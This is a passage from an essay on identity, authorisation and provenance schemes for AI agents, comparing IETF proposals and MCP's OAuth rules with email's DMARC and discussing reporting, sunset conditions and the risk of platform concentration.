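Most of the agent proposals at the IETF deal with who an agent is and what it may do. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) sets requirements for gateways between organisations. A gateway checks an outside agent's credentials and the chain of permissions behind its request, then exchanges those credentials for a narrower credential that works on the other side. The credentials must name both the agent and the person or company it acts for.

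*Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* surveys several more proposals, along with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The November 2025 edition of MCP's authorisation rules requires OAuth 2.1, a version of the common method by which a user lets one program use another service without sharing a password. The proposals place different demands on intermediaries:

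| Proposal | Who could enforce it | Can an intermediary comply early? |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues' framework | the gateway, or the service behind it | partly, since both sides must recognise the credentials |
| WIMSE draft, which ties an agent's identity to its owner | the company that runs the infrastructure | yes, inside its own systems |
| Agent Identity Protocol, with portable identities and a signed chain of permissions | the service that receives the request | yes, but services must be able to read the chain |
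| A second Agent Identity Protocol, from a team with NVIDIA researchers, which checks tool calls at a proxy | the operator of the proxy | yes, alongside existing permissions |
| Agent Identity Registry, which ranks agents partly by hardware keys | services that give higher ranks more access | often only at the lowest rank, for lack of suitable hardware |
| MCP's authorisation rules | the tool's server | yes, one connection at a time |

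A company that can enforce a rule may not have a reason to. Gmail could make demands of senders because they needed to reach its users. A supplier that refused orders from agents without the right credentials might lose sales to a competitor. A large buyer has more leverage because it can tell the firms that sell it summaries to attach the supplier's signed terms or lose the contract.

None of these identity schemes would reveal the missing minimum order, since an agent with a valid identity and permission to read the price list can still omit that minimum. MCP's rules cover the connection between an agent and a tool's server, but not how that server deals with other services or whether it alters what it returns. A2A's messages have no dedicated signature field. A provenance requirement would therefore have to cover the content as well as the agent.

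### Reports and an end date for agent schemes

The supplier also needs to know what others pass on in its name. King and colleagues' architecture sends audit records to an optional evidence service, and MCP doesn't specify what a tool's server must log. According to *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent*, the OpenID Foundation found in 2025 that services typically log an agent's request as if the user had made it directly. A company with such logs can't count how often agents act for its customers.

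A scheme for agents could borrow DMARC's reports. The supplier would publish a reporting address next to its public key, and buyers' software would send a daily summary:

```
reported by:       buyer.example
claimed source:    supplier.example
via research.example:    412 results, 412 with valid signature
via summaries.example:   388 results,   0 with valid signature
```

The supplier would learn from the report that one firm was passing on its terms without proof, and could offer that firm the signed list or warn buyers. The report would also show which companies were considering a purchase, so buyers might agree to send only totals through a neutral service.

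Agent schemes also need a condition for ending. The proposal to retire ARC had no usage figures to draw on. An agent scheme could choose at the start what to measure, such as how often a record changed a receiver's decision and how often that decision proved right. If after two years the records mattered only between companies that already had contracts with each other, the scheme's designers could limit it to those companies and stop asking others to adopt it.

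### A few platforms could decide whose agents count

Large platforms could make adoption faster than it was in email. DMARC was almost nine years old when the 2024 rules began, but those rules took only four months to go from announcement to enforcement. If a few companies hosted most purchasing agents, they could agree on a format and refuse unsigned terms above a certain value. Developers would have to comply quickly, and they would have less old software to replace than mail operators did.

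Those companies would also gain a lot of power over everyone else. Berezin found that Google and Microsoft together received the mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that accept mail, and warned that a policy decision at either company affects the whole system. The share of these domains that ran their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in 2026. Berezin says that a new independent server has trouble getting its mail accepted at scale.

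The danger is greater if the platforms issue the identities too. Microsoft and Okta already sell systems for managing agents' identities. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* points out that an agent registered in Microsoft's system can't present a portable credential to a service outside Microsoft. A small firm's agent might then need an account with each platform, and a platform could refuse to give a competitor one.

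Email avoided that problem because the bank publishes its keys under its own domain and doesn't need Google's permission to sign a message. Agent platforms could likewise accept signatures made with suppliers' own keys, and give a specific reason whenever they refuse one. They would still choose which valid signatures to trust, just as Gmail can send a correctly signed message to the spam folder.
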